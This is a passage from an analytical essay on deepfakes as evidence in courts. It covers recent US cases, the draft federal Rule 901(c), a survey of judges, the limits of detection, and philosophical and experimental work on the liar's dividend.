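The dissenters also asked who could authenticate such a video in future. An abuser is unlikely to vouch for a recording of his own crime, and the majority agreed that child victims do not have to testify, so the task often falls to experts. Troutman cited a 2020 article in which Riana Pfefferkorn estimated that only a handful of expert witnesses were qualified to assess suspected deepfakes and that they could charge a great deal. Singas raised the example of a criminal defendant whose alibi depends on a video. If prosecutors called it a deepfake,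 he might have to pay for an expert or give up his right not to testify.

Singas exaggerated in accusing the majority of returning an abused child to an abuser's care. The daughter was an adult by then, and the mother had moved out of the boyfriend's home in 2022. Her son, who was still in foster care, had been away from her for about four years. Either the videos were genuine and the court discarded the only direct evidence of serious abuse, or a hacker's forgery had separated a family.

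In *A new wrinkle in video authentication in New York*, Dollinger (2026), a retired judge, says the court appears to have made a new rule for video. *In Deepfake Era, NY High Court Probes Evidence Standards* (Daley, 2026) reports that defence lawyers called the decision a "clarion call" for verification. Wilson presented the decision as an ordinary application of *Patterson* and said that circumstantial evidence could still help to authenticate a video. The opinion doesn't make clear how much would be enough. It distinguishes an earlier case about a rap video on YouTube, but in that case a witness had heard the defendant talk about filming the video and had watched it online soon afterwards. Few people will have that kind of knowledge about a hidden or hacked camera.

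### The victim's identification in *State v. Amyda*

*Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes the Iowa case, in which a woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she was asleep. She recognised her bedroom, her clothing, her body and a distinctive tattoo on the abuser's hand, and identified him as Max Amyda. Police never found the device that recorded the video and could not establish the file's history.

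Amyda's lawyer argued that prosecutors needed a witness who had seen the events or could explain how the recording was made. The lawyer also objected that the video was a copy and that AI can produce convincing fakes. The trial judge admitted the video, and a jury convicted Amyda of sexual abuse.

The Iowa Supreme Court upheld the conviction on 9 October 2026. Justice Mansfield, who is also a liaison to the federal evidence committee, wrote the decision, which was unanimous according to LexBlog. The court held that the woman's detailed identification was enough for a jury to find that the video showed what prosecutors said it did. Under Iowa's rule on copies, a challenge to the original's authenticity must raise a genuine question. Amyda's lawyer had pointed to well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video.

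The woman's testimony had the weakness that worried the New York majority. She had been asleep, so she could identify the room and her own body but could not confirm what happened. Someone with enough pictures of her, the bedroom and the tattoo could in theory have made a fake. But she knew her own body and belongings far better than a visiting police officer knows a stranger's living room. Amyda also put his theory to the jury throughout the trial.

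The two courts started from different tests. Iowa, like the federal courts, asks whether a jury could reasonably find the item genuine. New York requires proof that the evidence is genuine and that nobody has tampered with it. The Erie County videos would very probably have met Iowa's test. It is hard to say whether the Iowa video would have met New York's, because prosecutors knew even less about where it came from than Erie County knew about its clips.

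Iowa's approach is closer to what most American courts have done. In *Mooney v. State* (2024), Maryland's highest court said that a proponent "need not rule out all possibilities" that a video is false. But the New York majority's worry about altered video also appears in another 2026 opinion, published by FindLaw. That opinion lists changing technology as an added concern, because tools for making hard-to-detect edits to video have existed since at least 2017.

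### Two proven fabrications

The first well-known American case of a deepfake offered as genuine evidence was *Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield*, a housing dispute in Alameda County, California. The plaintiffs submitted two videos of a supposed witness, Geri Haas. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the speaker's voice was monotone, that she showed little emotion, and that her mouth movements did not match her words. Papers that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) considered in May reproduce much of the judge's reasoning.

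Kolakowski could compare the videos with a genuine recording of Haas, in which the accent, gestures and pauses were very different. The metadata in one file listed an iPhone 6 as the recording device, but the plaintiffs' account depended on features that only an iPhone 15 or later has. Another exhibit, supposedly a picture from a home security camera, showed a man in colour against a black-and-white background.

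In September 2025 Kolakowski ended the plaintiffs' case as a punishment. She still suspected their other exhibits, but wrote that the court "does not have the time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine them. Daniel Capra, the federal committee's reporter, described the fake as apparently one of the worst ever. If a judge needed a very bad fake and a genuine recording of the same person to be sure, a better fake might easily have gone undetected.

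In a federal case in Texas, a grand jury indicted an innocent person because an informant had given the government false audiovisual recordings. Prosecutors later dropped the case against that person without giving a reason in the court file. The informant pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice in *United States v. Hernandez*, and the details came out in open court only at the sentencing hearing on 21 January 2026. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency that traced the case, does not say how the informant made the recordings, so there is no established link to AI.

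A stricter authentication rule would not have prevented the indictment, because a grand jury hears only the prosecution's side and most rules of evidence do not apply there. The threatening message in Schlegel's example would raise a similar problem, because a judge may grant a temporary restraining order before hearing from the other person. In both situations, nobody is present who knows the recording is false and has a reason to object.

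### Claims without much evidence

In several other cases, one side called a recording fake and the judge rejected the claim. The plaintiff in *DeMissie v. Ford* sued after a confrontation with security staff at a Las Vegas casino. He said someone had inserted words he never spoke into the footage, and pointed to a jolt of 2.44 seconds in the picture. The police and the casino supplied sworn statements or an expert report that the files were original, and the judge watched the files and found no sign of alteration. The plaintiff lost on that point, but his opponents had paid for an expert and the judge had spent time on the footage.

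In *Burnley v. Valentin*, a dispute about a settlement in Virginia, the defendant said a recorded phone call was a deepfake. The court held a hearing and accepted the recording because a witness recognised the defendant's voice. The committee's reporter pointed out that a good voice clone could fool such a witness.

The defendant in *United States v. Martinez* claimed that some wiretap recordings were fabricated and asked to inspect the equipment that had captured them. A federal judge in California refused, ruling that the government would be able to authenticate the recordings and that the defendant could take his argument to the jury. His claim may well have been baseless, but if it was true, the equipment was one of the few places where he could have found proof.

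### How draft Rule 901(c) would work

The federal committee has drafted a new Rule 901(c) for disputes over alleged deepfakes. Suppose a woman sues her former employer for age discrimination. She offers an audio recording in which her manager seems to say she is too old for promotion, and the company says she made it with a voice-cloning program.

The company would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that somebody had fabricated the recording with generative AI. Saying that voice cloning is easy would not be enough. The company might offer testimony from an expert who found an identical breath in four places, and travel records showing that the manager was on a plane at the time.

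The woman would then have to persuade the judge that the recording was more likely than not authentic. Testimony from a colleague who recognised the manager's voice would satisfy the ordinary rule, but usually not this higher standard, because a clone might fool the colleague too. She could let an examiner inspect her phone, or call someone who had been in the room. If the judge was still unpersuaded, the jury would not hear the recording.

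The company would also have to give her reasonable notice before trial that it planned to offer evidence of fabrication. The draft sets no fixed deadline, because a party may discover signs of a fake late. A judge could excuse a lack of notice. The procedure would apply even to items that normally need no outside proof of authenticity, such as newspapers.

The table compares the draft with the present rule, assuming that a witness has already vouched for the recording.

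| Situation | Present federal rule | Draft Rule 901(c) |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent says only that it might be a deepfake | Jury hears it | Jury hears it |
| The opponent has real evidence of AI fabrication, but the judge thinks the recording is probably genuine | Jury hears it | Jury hears it |
| The opponent has such evidence and the judge thinks the recording is probably fake, but reasonable jurors could disagree | Jury hears it | Judge excludes it |
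| No reasonable juror could find it genuine | Judge excludes it | Judge excludes it |

The draft therefore changes the result only in the third situation. In the second situation, the company could still present its expert and its travel records to the jury.

If the company had no evidence, its lawyer might still tell the jurors that nobody can trust recordings any more. The draft rule's text does not forbid this, but the accompanying note explains how judges can already stop it. They can exclude general evidence about fakery that would confuse the jury. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court upheld a judge's decision to exclude a demonstration of how easily people can fake text messages, because nothing connected it with the messages in the case. Judges can also control what lawyers say. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal judge in New York overturned a judgment for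 the defendant after its lawyer claimed, without basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

### Problems with the draft

The draft applies only to generative AI. If the woman had spliced the recording with ordinary editing software, the lower standard would apply even though the result was just as false. The company might also be able to prove that the recording was false without knowing how she had made it. For example, the recordings in *Hernandez* were certainly false, but nobody has established that AI was involved.

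The law professor Rebecca Delfino persuaded the committee to use the narrower term. She argued that a rule covering all artificial intelligence might cover a security video that someone had merely sharpened. Her concern is reasonable, but the line between sharpening and generating is unclear, as AI-sharpened photographs from the war with Iran showed. Furman reports that the committee wanted expert advice on whether the rule should cover all AI.

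It is also unclear whether a sworn denial would meet the first requirement. If the manager testified that he had never said those words, a jury could believe him and conclude that the recording was fake. If such testimony is enough, almost any party willing to testify could demand the higher standard. But an honest person who cannot afford an expert may have no way to start the inquiry if a denial is not enough.

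The opponent also needs access to the evidence. The woman holds the phone, and the company may have only a copy of the file. Martinez could not inspect the wiretap equipment, and the sub-postmasters in the Horizon cases could not get the fault records that would have helped them. The draft requires the opponent to give notice but creates no new right to see the original device or file. A judge could reduce this problem by ordering the proponent to hand over the original before deciding whether the opponent had shown enough.

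### Rival proposals

Maura Grossman, a lawyer and computer scientist, and Paul Grimm, the former judge who wrote the *Lorraine* opinion on digital evidence, proposed a different second step. Under the later version, the opponent must show that a jury could reasonably find that someone used AI to alter or fabricate the item. The judge then admits the item only if its value as evidence outweighs the unfair harm it might do to the opponent.

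This would let a judge consider what is at stake, since a doubtful recording of a confession could do far more damage than one of a business meeting. But the judge cannot weigh the value of a confession without deciding how likely it is to be real. Under the committee's draft, the judge would address that question directly, which should be easier to apply and to review on appeal.

Delfino had earlier proposed that the judge decide whether an item is authentic and then tell the jury to accept that decision. This would prevent lawyers from confusing jurors with unfounded deepfake claims, but jurors could not correct a judge who had been fooled. A criminal defendant could also object that the procedure took an important factual question away from the jury.

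Other lawyers think no new rule is necessary. Edward Cheng, whose essay on trust in evidence also appeared in the committee's papers, argues that jurors will adjust as fakes become more common. Jonathan Mayer, a former chief AI officer at the US Justice Department, told NBC News that officials there had generally found existing law sufficient, though he warned that this could change quickly. *Amyda* also supports waiting, because the Iowa courts, without a new rule, rejected a bare claim of fakery much as the draft rule would.

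Capra responds in the committee's papers that existing law is too weak when real evidence supports a deepfake claim, because the recording will usually still go to the jury. He thinks judges will be better than jurors at spotting fakes, partly because they will see more of them. He also cites *M.S.* as evidence that courts need guidance, but a federal amendment would not bind New York's courts and could serve only as a model for them.

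### What federal judges reported

In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center sent a survey about deepfakes to federal trial and bankruptcy judges and to judges of two specialised courts. It received 931 replies, a response rate of 45 per cent. Only 15 judges said that a party in one of their cases had challenged a recording or photograph as a deepfake in 2024 or 2025. Ten had seen one challenge, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four, for a total of 24 to 28.

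Even this small number may be too high. Four of the judges gave enough detail for researchers to identify their cases. One dispute was about a zoomed-in clip from 2022, which was not the kind of manipulation the committee had in mind. Another dated from 2023, and the expert report supporting the challenge arrived too late. The third case was *Hernandez*. In the fourth, the researchers could find no record of a dispute.

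Among the judges who had never handled a challenge and answered the question, 82 per cent said they would require the challenger to make some initial showing, but they disagreed on what it should be. Of the 679 who described it, 42 per cent wanted at least minimal evidence, such as an affidavit, while 35 per cent would accept an argument that gave a reason for suspicion. The draft rule requires evidence, so it would be stricter than the standard many of these judges would apply.

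The judges who had never faced a challenge favoured an amendment by 55 to 45 per cent. Those who had faced one opposed it by ten to five, though 15 people are too few to conclude much from the difference. The judges who had faced a challenge were almost evenly split between those who had required an initial showing and those who had not.

The survey could not count fakes that nobody noticed. It also missed disputes that ended in a settlement or guilty plea before a judge heard about them. It did not cover state courts, which handle most family disputes and criminal cases, and more than half of the federal judges did not reply. Erica Yew, a California judge, told NBC News that she knew of no central place where courts could report faked evidence, and that she thought such evidence was much more common than publicly reported.

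But the survey is more useful for judging whether Rule 901(c) is needed. The draft rule applies only when an opponent suspects a fake and can produce evidence of it, so it would do nothing about the fakes that the survey missed. If few parties challenge evidence as fake, judges would seldom use the rule.

Furman reports that on 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to publish the draft for comment because there were few examples of courts facing the problem. It kept the text ready and planned to ask technical experts and lawyers at its autumn meeting whether an amendment was needed "now, in the future, or at all". By November, officials were reportedly close to shelving the judiciary's AI rules project, which also includes proposed Rule 707 on the reliability of AI output.

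The drawback of waiting is that federal rules take a long time to make. If the committee had approved the draft for comment in May 2026, the rule could have taken effect in December 2028 at the earliest. Each year of delay would normally push that date back by a year.

### Detecting fakes by eye and by software

People are poor at spotting deepfakes. In a 2023 experiment by Andrew Lewis and colleagues, participants watched five videos after a warning that at least one was a deepfake. Only 21.6 per cent correctly picked out the fake and nothing else, barely more than the 20 per cent expected from choosing one video at random. Wilson cites the study's finding that participants familiar with the actor in the fake did no better. That is a reason for caution when a witness swears that a recording shows someone they recognise, although knowing a film actor is different from knowing a friend or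 relative.

General-purpose chatbots are also bad at detecting AI-generated video. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false information, removed the visible watermarks from 20 videos made with OpenAI's Sora and showed them to three chatbots. Grok failed to identify the videos as AI-generated 95 per cent of the time, ChatGPT 92.5 per cent and Gemini 78 per cent. With the watermarks left in, Grok still failed 30 per cent of the time and ChatGPT 7.5 per cent, while Gemini identified them all. The sample was small, but a party should not rely on a chatbot's opinion to prove that a video is real. The Venezuelan minister used one for the opposite purpose, to suggest that the boat strike video was fake.

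Specialised detection programs can do well in laboratory tests, but their accuracy falls on videos made by newer generators or compressed by social media sites. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules included in its materials an article that criticises programs for giving a score, such as an 86 per cent likelihood of fakery, without considering other explanations. Compression or odd lighting might have produced the pattern the program detected. Before relying on such a score, a judge would need to know how often the program gives similar scores to genuine videos of the same kind and quality.

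In another article in the committee's papers, Lars Daniel, a digital forensics examiner, says he gets the most consistent results from examining the device that supposedly made the recording. On a phone, he can check whether a photograph fits among the others in the camera roll, which app created it, and whether its location and time match other records. If someone produces a screenshot of a threatening message, he can look for the message in the phone's database and backups, and if there is no trace of it, the screenshot is probably fake.

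This method is much harder to fool than a program that analyzes only the picture, because the forger has to make many separate records agree. But a photograph of an AI-generated image on a screen may still pass as an ordinary one, although Daniel says an experienced examiner can often spot it. The method is also expensive and needs the original device, so it could not have helped in *Amyda*, where the police never found one.

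### State and Canadian approaches

Some American courts have given judges practical help without changing the rules. The National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute published a short guide for judges who suspect that an exhibit is AI-generated. It suggests asking where the item came from, who had access to it, whether anyone altered it and what other evidence supports it. These questions would have helped in *M.S.*, where the county's lawyer never asked its main witness whether he had examined the videos for tampering.

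Canada's general law on electronic documents, like the American federal rule, sets a low threshold for authentication. Under the Canada Evidence Act, the party offering a document needs only evidence capable of supporting a finding that it is what it appears to be. The act also presumes that a computer system's records are intact if there is evidence that the system was working properly and nothing suggests otherwise. A working phone can still store a deepfake, so the presumption does little to show whether a video on it is real.

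A 2025 Louisiana law requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to check that evidence is authentic before they offer it to a court. Lawyers break the law if they offer evidence that they knew or should have known was false or artificially manipulated and don't disclose this.

This duty applies even if the other side doesn't suspect a fake, whereas the draft federal rule depends on an opponent who can produce evidence of one. A lawyer who received a recording like the one in Schlegel's example would have to ask the client for the phone and check where the message came from. But many people ask for restraining orders without a lawyer, and the duty does not apply to them.

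## Whether cheap fakes break the older remedies

Louisiana's law and the draft federal rule would both keep some fakes away from jurors who might believe them. Cheng, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, thinks jurors can manage without new rules, because they will trust recordings less as fakes become easier to make. If he is right, courts can keep using the methods they developed for photographs and tapes. But his argument depends on how accurately jurors adjust their trust, and some people with genuine recordings may then find it much harder to be believed.

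### Trust in the medium and trust in the source

Until recently a convincing fake video took special software, skill and many hours of work, so people could reasonably believe most videos they saw. Cheng expects that confidence to fall if anyone can make a passable forgery. Jurors would then have to ask who is presenting a video and whether to believe that person, much as the old rule of pictorial testimony required for photographs. That rule could make sense again if fakes become easy to make, though Cheng thinks it had things "exactly backwards" while they were rare, because a clear picture did more to support the witness than the witness did to support the picture.

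Recordings might also keep some value of their own if detection programs keep up with forgers or phones digitally sign the pictures they take. Cheng concludes that the existing rules can work either way, because they already let a party rely on a witness or on a reliable process.

He accepts that jurors will misjudge some recordings while they learn. But he argues that juries also put too much faith in eyewitnesses, and that courts mostly deal with this through cross-examination, expert testimony and an occasional instruction from the judge. The comparison is less reassuring than he suggests, because juries still overrate eyewitnesses after centuries of hearing them. In *State v. Henderson* (2011), which he cites in a footnote, New Jersey's highest court decided that jurors needed more help than the ordinary rules gave them. It required instructions about eyewitness reliability and set up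 a hearing for judges to screen the testimony first.

### How the base rate changes the value of a check

Bayes' formula gives the chance that an item is fake after it has passed a check. Let b be the share of all items that are fake, f the share of fakes that pass, and g the share of genuine items that pass. The fake share of the items that pass is then:

(b × f) ÷ (b × f + (1 − b) × g)

Suppose an ordinary check, such as asking a witness who knows the scene, passes 95 per cent of genuine items and 30 per cent of fakes. A strict provenance check, which requires a signed history or a complete chain of custody, passes 60 per cent of genuine items and 1 per cent of fakes. The table applies these invented figures to 100,000 items, first with 1 fake in every 1,000 and then with 1 in every 5.

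| Fakes among 100,000 items | Check | Fakes passed | Genuine items rejected | Fake share of passed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Ordinary | 30 | 4,995 | 0.03% |
| 100 | Strict | 1 | 39,960 | 0.002% |
| 20,000 | Ordinary | 6,000 | 4,000 | 7.3% |
| 20,000 | Strict | 200 | 32,000 | 0.4% |

The ordinary check works equally well in both situations, but an item that passes it is more than 200 times as likely to be fake when fakes are common as when they are rare. Jurors who still assumed that fakes were rare would trust these items far too much. Jurors who read a lot about deepfakes could make the opposite mistake. If they assumed that 1 item in 5 was fake when the real figure was 1 in 1,000, they would think a recording that passed had a 7 per cent chance of being fake, and some would call that reasonable doubt.

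The strict check is not worthwhile when fakes are rare, because it rejects about 1,200 more genuine items for each extra fake it stops. When 1 item in 5 is fake, that number falls to about five. A stricter rule may become worthwhile as forgery spreads, which Cheng does not allow for when he says the rules can stay the same. But the strict check still rejects 40 per cent of genuine items, and even when 1 item in 5 is fake, most of the items it rejects are genuine.

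*Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, an experiment by Andrew Lewis and colleagues, showed that knowing how common fakes are doesn't help people identify them. A warning that only makes people more suspicious will also make them reject more genuine pictures. For this reason, *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) tested each of its teaching methods on real images as well as fake ones.

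### Why disputes are a poor guide to the base rate

Jurors and judges also need some way to find out how common fakes are. Recordings that somebody has called fake in court are an unreliable guide, because they are not a random sample. A person who knows she never said the words on a tape has good reason to dispute it, and so does a guilty person who has no better defence against a genuine tape. The sample leaves out recordings that both sides accept or that hardly matter to the case.

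Suppose parties offer 10,000 recordings in a year and 100 of them are fake. Opponents dispute 60 of the fakes and 2 per cent of the genuine recordings, or 198. About 23 per cent of the disputed recordings are then fake, compared with 1 per cent of all recordings. The next year, the number of fakes is the same and opponents again dispute 60 of them, but more defendants allege deepfakes, and opponents dispute 10 per cent of the genuine recordings, or 990. Fewer than 6 per cent of the disputed recordings are then fake. A judge might conclude that forgery was declining, although the number of fakes had not changed.

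In each year, 40 fakes go undisputed, like the false recordings that led to an indictment in *Hernandez*. News reports are no better a sample, because reporters can cover only fakes that somebody caught. And nobody can use the few challenges that judges reported to the Federal Judicial Center to work out how suspicious a juror should be.

Cheng is probably right that people's estimates of how common forgery is will rise as it becomes more common. But he gives no reason to expect those estimates to settle near the true rate, which nobody knows.

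### Recordings as a check on what people say

Rini (2020) argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that the main danger is a loss of honesty. We learn about most public events from what other people tell us, and a recording can show that somebody lied. In 1974 President Nixon had to hand over a tape of himself ordering the CIA to interfere with the FBI's Watergate inquiry. Even his closest defenders turned on him, and he resigned within weeks.

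Rini, a philosopher at York University in Canada, thinks recordings have an even more important effect on people who aren't recorded. A witness who knows that a stranger's phone may have caught the event has a reason to be careful and truthful. When Donald Trump hinted in 2017 that he might have tapes of James Comey, the FBI director he had just fired, he reminded people that Comey had a strong reason to tell the truth about their conversations. Comey would have known that presidents had recorded visitors before.

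Cheap fakes could weaken both effects even if they fool no one. Rini imagines a series of public disputes in which a damaging recording appears, the person in it calls it a deepfake, and opinion divides along party lines. After several of these disputes, liars would have less reason to fear being exposed by a recording.

An obvious objection is that Photoshop had already made pictures easy to fake without any such collapse. Rini answers that video has helped sustain trust in photographs, because people who doubt a still picture ask to see the footage. She also points out that faking a video quickly used to be hard. In 2016 a reporter accused Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, of grabbing her arm. The campaign said that no camera had caught the incident, but reporters then found two videos of it from different angles. At the time, hardly anyone could have forged a matching pair overnight.

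That argument is stronger now than when she made it, because a forger can produce both angles in minutes. But matching footage from two unconnected organisations is still good evidence, since a forger would have to deceive or recruit both. We can likewise check the accounts of two witnesses who have never met against each other, even though each offers only words. So Rini seems to go too far when she thinks that a recording only as good as its maker's word can no longer keep other people honest.

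She also doesn't measure how much more truthful people became after recording spread, and says only that she suspects lying has declined. Her article looked perhaps five or ten years ahead from 2020, and the evidence so far is mixed. Venezuela's communications minister called the boat strike video AI-made, but members of Congress still believed the longer recording, probably because of who had kept it, which is roughly what Cheng would predict.

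### How much information a video carries

*The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), by the philosopher Don Fallis, argues that deepfakes reduce the amount of information videos carry. In his view, how much information a video carries about an event depends on how much it changes the probability that the event happened. Videos carry less information the more often they show events that never happened.

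Suppose 1 mayor in 100 takes bribes, and half of those mayors are filmed doing it. If 1 honest mayor in 10,000 also appears in a similar video, a mayor shown taking a bribe is about 98 per cent likely to have taken one. If fakes raise the share of honest mayors who appear in such videos to 1 in 100, that likelihood falls to about 34 per cent, even though the videos of guilty mayors are the same.

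*Real Fakes* adds that fakes can interfere with knowledge even when they don't stop people from believing the truth. A voter who believes a genuine bribery video, when most videos like it are fake, is right partly by luck.

Fallis told Axios (*Philosophers tackle deepfakes*, 2019) that in a world of cheap deepfakes, videos would be "no more probative, than a drawing". The mayor example suggests that this goes too far. A 34 per cent chance of guilt is not enough to convict, but it is far above the 1 per cent chance before the video appeared, and it is enough to justify an investigation. A video becomes worthless as evidence only when honest mayors are as likely to appear in one as corrupt mayors. *Deepfakes Shallow Epistemic Graves*, a reply to Fallis, accepts that fakes may cause more false alarms but argues that the threat could still be negligible. That depends on how many fakes there are,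 so argument alone cannot settle the question.

An average for all videos also leaves out what a viewer may know about a particular one, such as who filmed it and whether anyone else saw the event. A court can spend a day finding this out about one recording, but someone scrolling through the news cannot. Fallis says in *Seeing is not believing* that people need some sources they can trust without much checking, because nobody has unlimited time and energy.

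### Habgood-Coote's reply from history

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, argues that trusting a recording has always been more like trusting other people than like seeing an event for yourself. When you read a thermometer, you rely on the people who designed, made and maintained it. When you believe a news photograph, you rely on photographers and editors who follow rules and punish those who break them. Deepfakes are another way to break these rules, so they make an imperfect system somewhat worse but don't change the kind of trust it involves.

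He also shows that the alarm is old. After the spirit photographer William Mumler's hearing, the *New York World* asked in May 1869, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" Two years later, the Paris photographer Eugène Appert sold scenes of atrocities by the Commune, the city's short-lived revolutionary government. He had posed actors, replaced their heads with those of real Communards, and pasted the figures onto street views. Film-makers used toy boats to depict naval battles of the 1898 Spanish-American War. That same year, the editor of a photography magazine wrote that "Everybody 'fakes'". In 1985 another magazine announced on its cover that digital retouching meant the end of photography as evidence of anything.

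Newspapers eventually got better, and Habgood-Coote uses the historian Andie Tucher's work to explain why. In the 1880s "fake" was a neutral word for embellishing a story. By the late 1890s reporters who wanted to be seen as professionals had made it an insult, and press photographers later used it against colleagues who altered pictures. He suggests that people could make "deepfake" an equally damaging word, and that closing forums and stopping people from making money from deepfake pornography might do more good than expensive detection tools.

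This history is good evidence that deepfakes did not end an age of honest pictures. It also shows that recovery can be slow. The *New York Evening Graphic* was still printing faked news scenes in the 1920s and 1930s, a generation after reporters had turned against faking. Shame works best on people with a job and a reputation to lose, such as Brian Walski. It has little effect on an anonymous account, or on a supplier like SalamPix that is several companies removed from the magazine that prints its pictures.

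Habgood-Coote also relied partly on the poor quality of deepfakes. He described a 2022 video of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, in which the head sat off-centre on the neck, and he stressed that a convincing fake required a lot of skill and computing power. His assessment was fair at the time but is now out of date. He also didn't count how many pictures were fake in any period, so we cannot tell from his history how much forgery the old system survived.

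### Experiments on the liar's dividend

All these writers are guessing about what happens when somebody calls a genuine recording fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested it in five online experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. Most read a transcript, but in two of the experiments some watched the video instead.

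In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw an invented one saying that the story was false or the video was a deepfake. One version of this response stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed the politician's opponents. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

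The false claims raised support for the politician when the scandal was reported in writing. Across the four experiments, support rose by 0.17 standard deviations when the claims stressed uncertainty and 0.21 when they blamed opponents, which political psychologists would call a medium effect. In the first experiment, about 44 per cent of those who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who saw a false claim. Supporters of the other party also became slightly less opposed.

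Three of the four tests against video showed no significant gain in support. The exception was in November 2022, when blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. Schiff and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including the recent elections and greater awareness of deepfakes. In the first experiment, 22 per cent of participants had never heard of deepfakes, compared with 8 per cent in the November 2022 experiment, though different survey companies supplied the two samples.

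The wording may partly explain the gap between text and video. A politician responding to a written report only had to deny it, while one responding to a video had to make the bolder claim that somebody had made a deepfake. The false claims did better than silence or an apology, but Schiff and colleagues describe them only as at least as effective as a simple denial. Some of the benefit may therefore come from simply denying a scandal, which politicians could do long before AI.

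It is also unclear how often the claims changed what people believed. Earlier experiments found no significant effect on belief in the scandal. The last one used a more direct question, whether the politician "really said" the words, and the share who thought so fell from 44 per cent to about 35, but that experiment used only text. The false claims did not generally reduce trust in the media. This counts a little against Rini's fear of a gradual collapse, but a single survey statement is a weak test of something she expects to take years.

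Newer work is less reassuring about video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, conclude from an experiment that dismissing genuine audiovisual evidence as fake may work for politicians. The results could differ from earlier ones because people have seen many more convincing fakes since 2022, or because the experiments were designed differently. Nobody seems to have repeated the same test every year, which would be the best way to find out whether the liar's dividend is growing.

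*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of social media comments, suggests that many people hardly consider whether a recording was made with AI. In March 2024 a news presenter posted a recording in which Sudan's army chief, General al-Burhan, appeared to order soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. Investigators found that it was AI-generated. The study found the theme of AI in only 10.3 per cent of the comments on the recording. Most people who rejected it did so because the story around it clashed with their politics. They were right that it was fake, but the same reasoning would lead them to reject a genuine recording that clashed with their politics.

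None of these studies resembles a trial, where an opponent can answer the claim and jurors must discuss it. But a claim of fakery can be useful in court even if it persuades nobody, as *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) points out about the International Criminal Court. The other side may have to find the original file, delay the hearing or hire an expert, as happened in *DeMissie*, the dispute about casino footage.

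### Who pays when trust moves to the source

A bank can answer a claim that its footage is fake by sending a security manager to court with maintenance logs, but a tenant who filmed a leaking ceiling on an old phone has only her own word. If the landlord's lawyer says her video is a deepfake, she may need an examiner she cannot afford. Livingston (2025), in *Deepfakes in the Courtroom*, expects such experts to make lawsuits more expensive. A phone that digitally signs its videos would help her only if she had used it to film the leak.

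*Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies which found that distortions and the visible flaws of deepfakes can both make a video less credible. Cheap cameras, bad light and messaging apps that compress files can also distort genuine footage. A witness in a war zone who could film for only a few seconds, with shaking hands, may therefore be believed less for reasons unrelated to her honesty.

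Cheng sees much of this danger, and ends his essay by asking what happens to groups whose honesty jurors may doubt from the start. Suppose a teenager's phone video shows a police officer hitting a man, but the officer's body camera seems to show something else. Before any check, a juror assumes that 2 per cent of police recordings and 30 per cent of teenagers' videos are fake. If both recordings pass the ordinary check described earlier, the juror should estimate about a 0.6 per cent chance that the police recording is fake and about a 12 per cent chance that the teenager's is. To lower that 12 per cent to about 0.7 per cent, the teenager's video would have to pass the strict check, which rejects 40 per cent of genuine recordings.

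The juror's arithmetic is correct. But if the 30 per cent came from prejudice, Bayes' formula does not remove the prejudice, and the teenager has to meet a much higher standard to be believed equally.

Recordings have reduced this disadvantage. Rini notes that people from marginalised groups often struggled to be believed in the nineteenth century, and that phone videos of police brutality have since helped Black Americans confront a disbelieving public. Cheng says that distrust of police testimony led to widespread use of body cameras. If courts come to trust video only when a credible person vouches for it, that person will often be the officer wearing the camera.

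Distrust can also hurt powerful institutions. Cheng worries about jurors who reject mainstream medicine or science, and thinks deep political division threatens courts more than deepfakes do, because jurors who share no trusted sources may be unable to agree on any facts. Signed histories do not solve this. Tech Policy Press' *In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More Than Ever* argues that a certificate of authenticity means little to someone who distrusts its issuer.

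The problem is hardest when the most credible source is also the one under suspicion, as with the boat strike recording that the US Defense Department has refused to release. When most people still believed what they saw on video, a fisherman who filmed the second strike on his phone could have contradicted the official clip. Now officials could call his video a deepfake, and he would probably need the department's own footage to prove them wrong.
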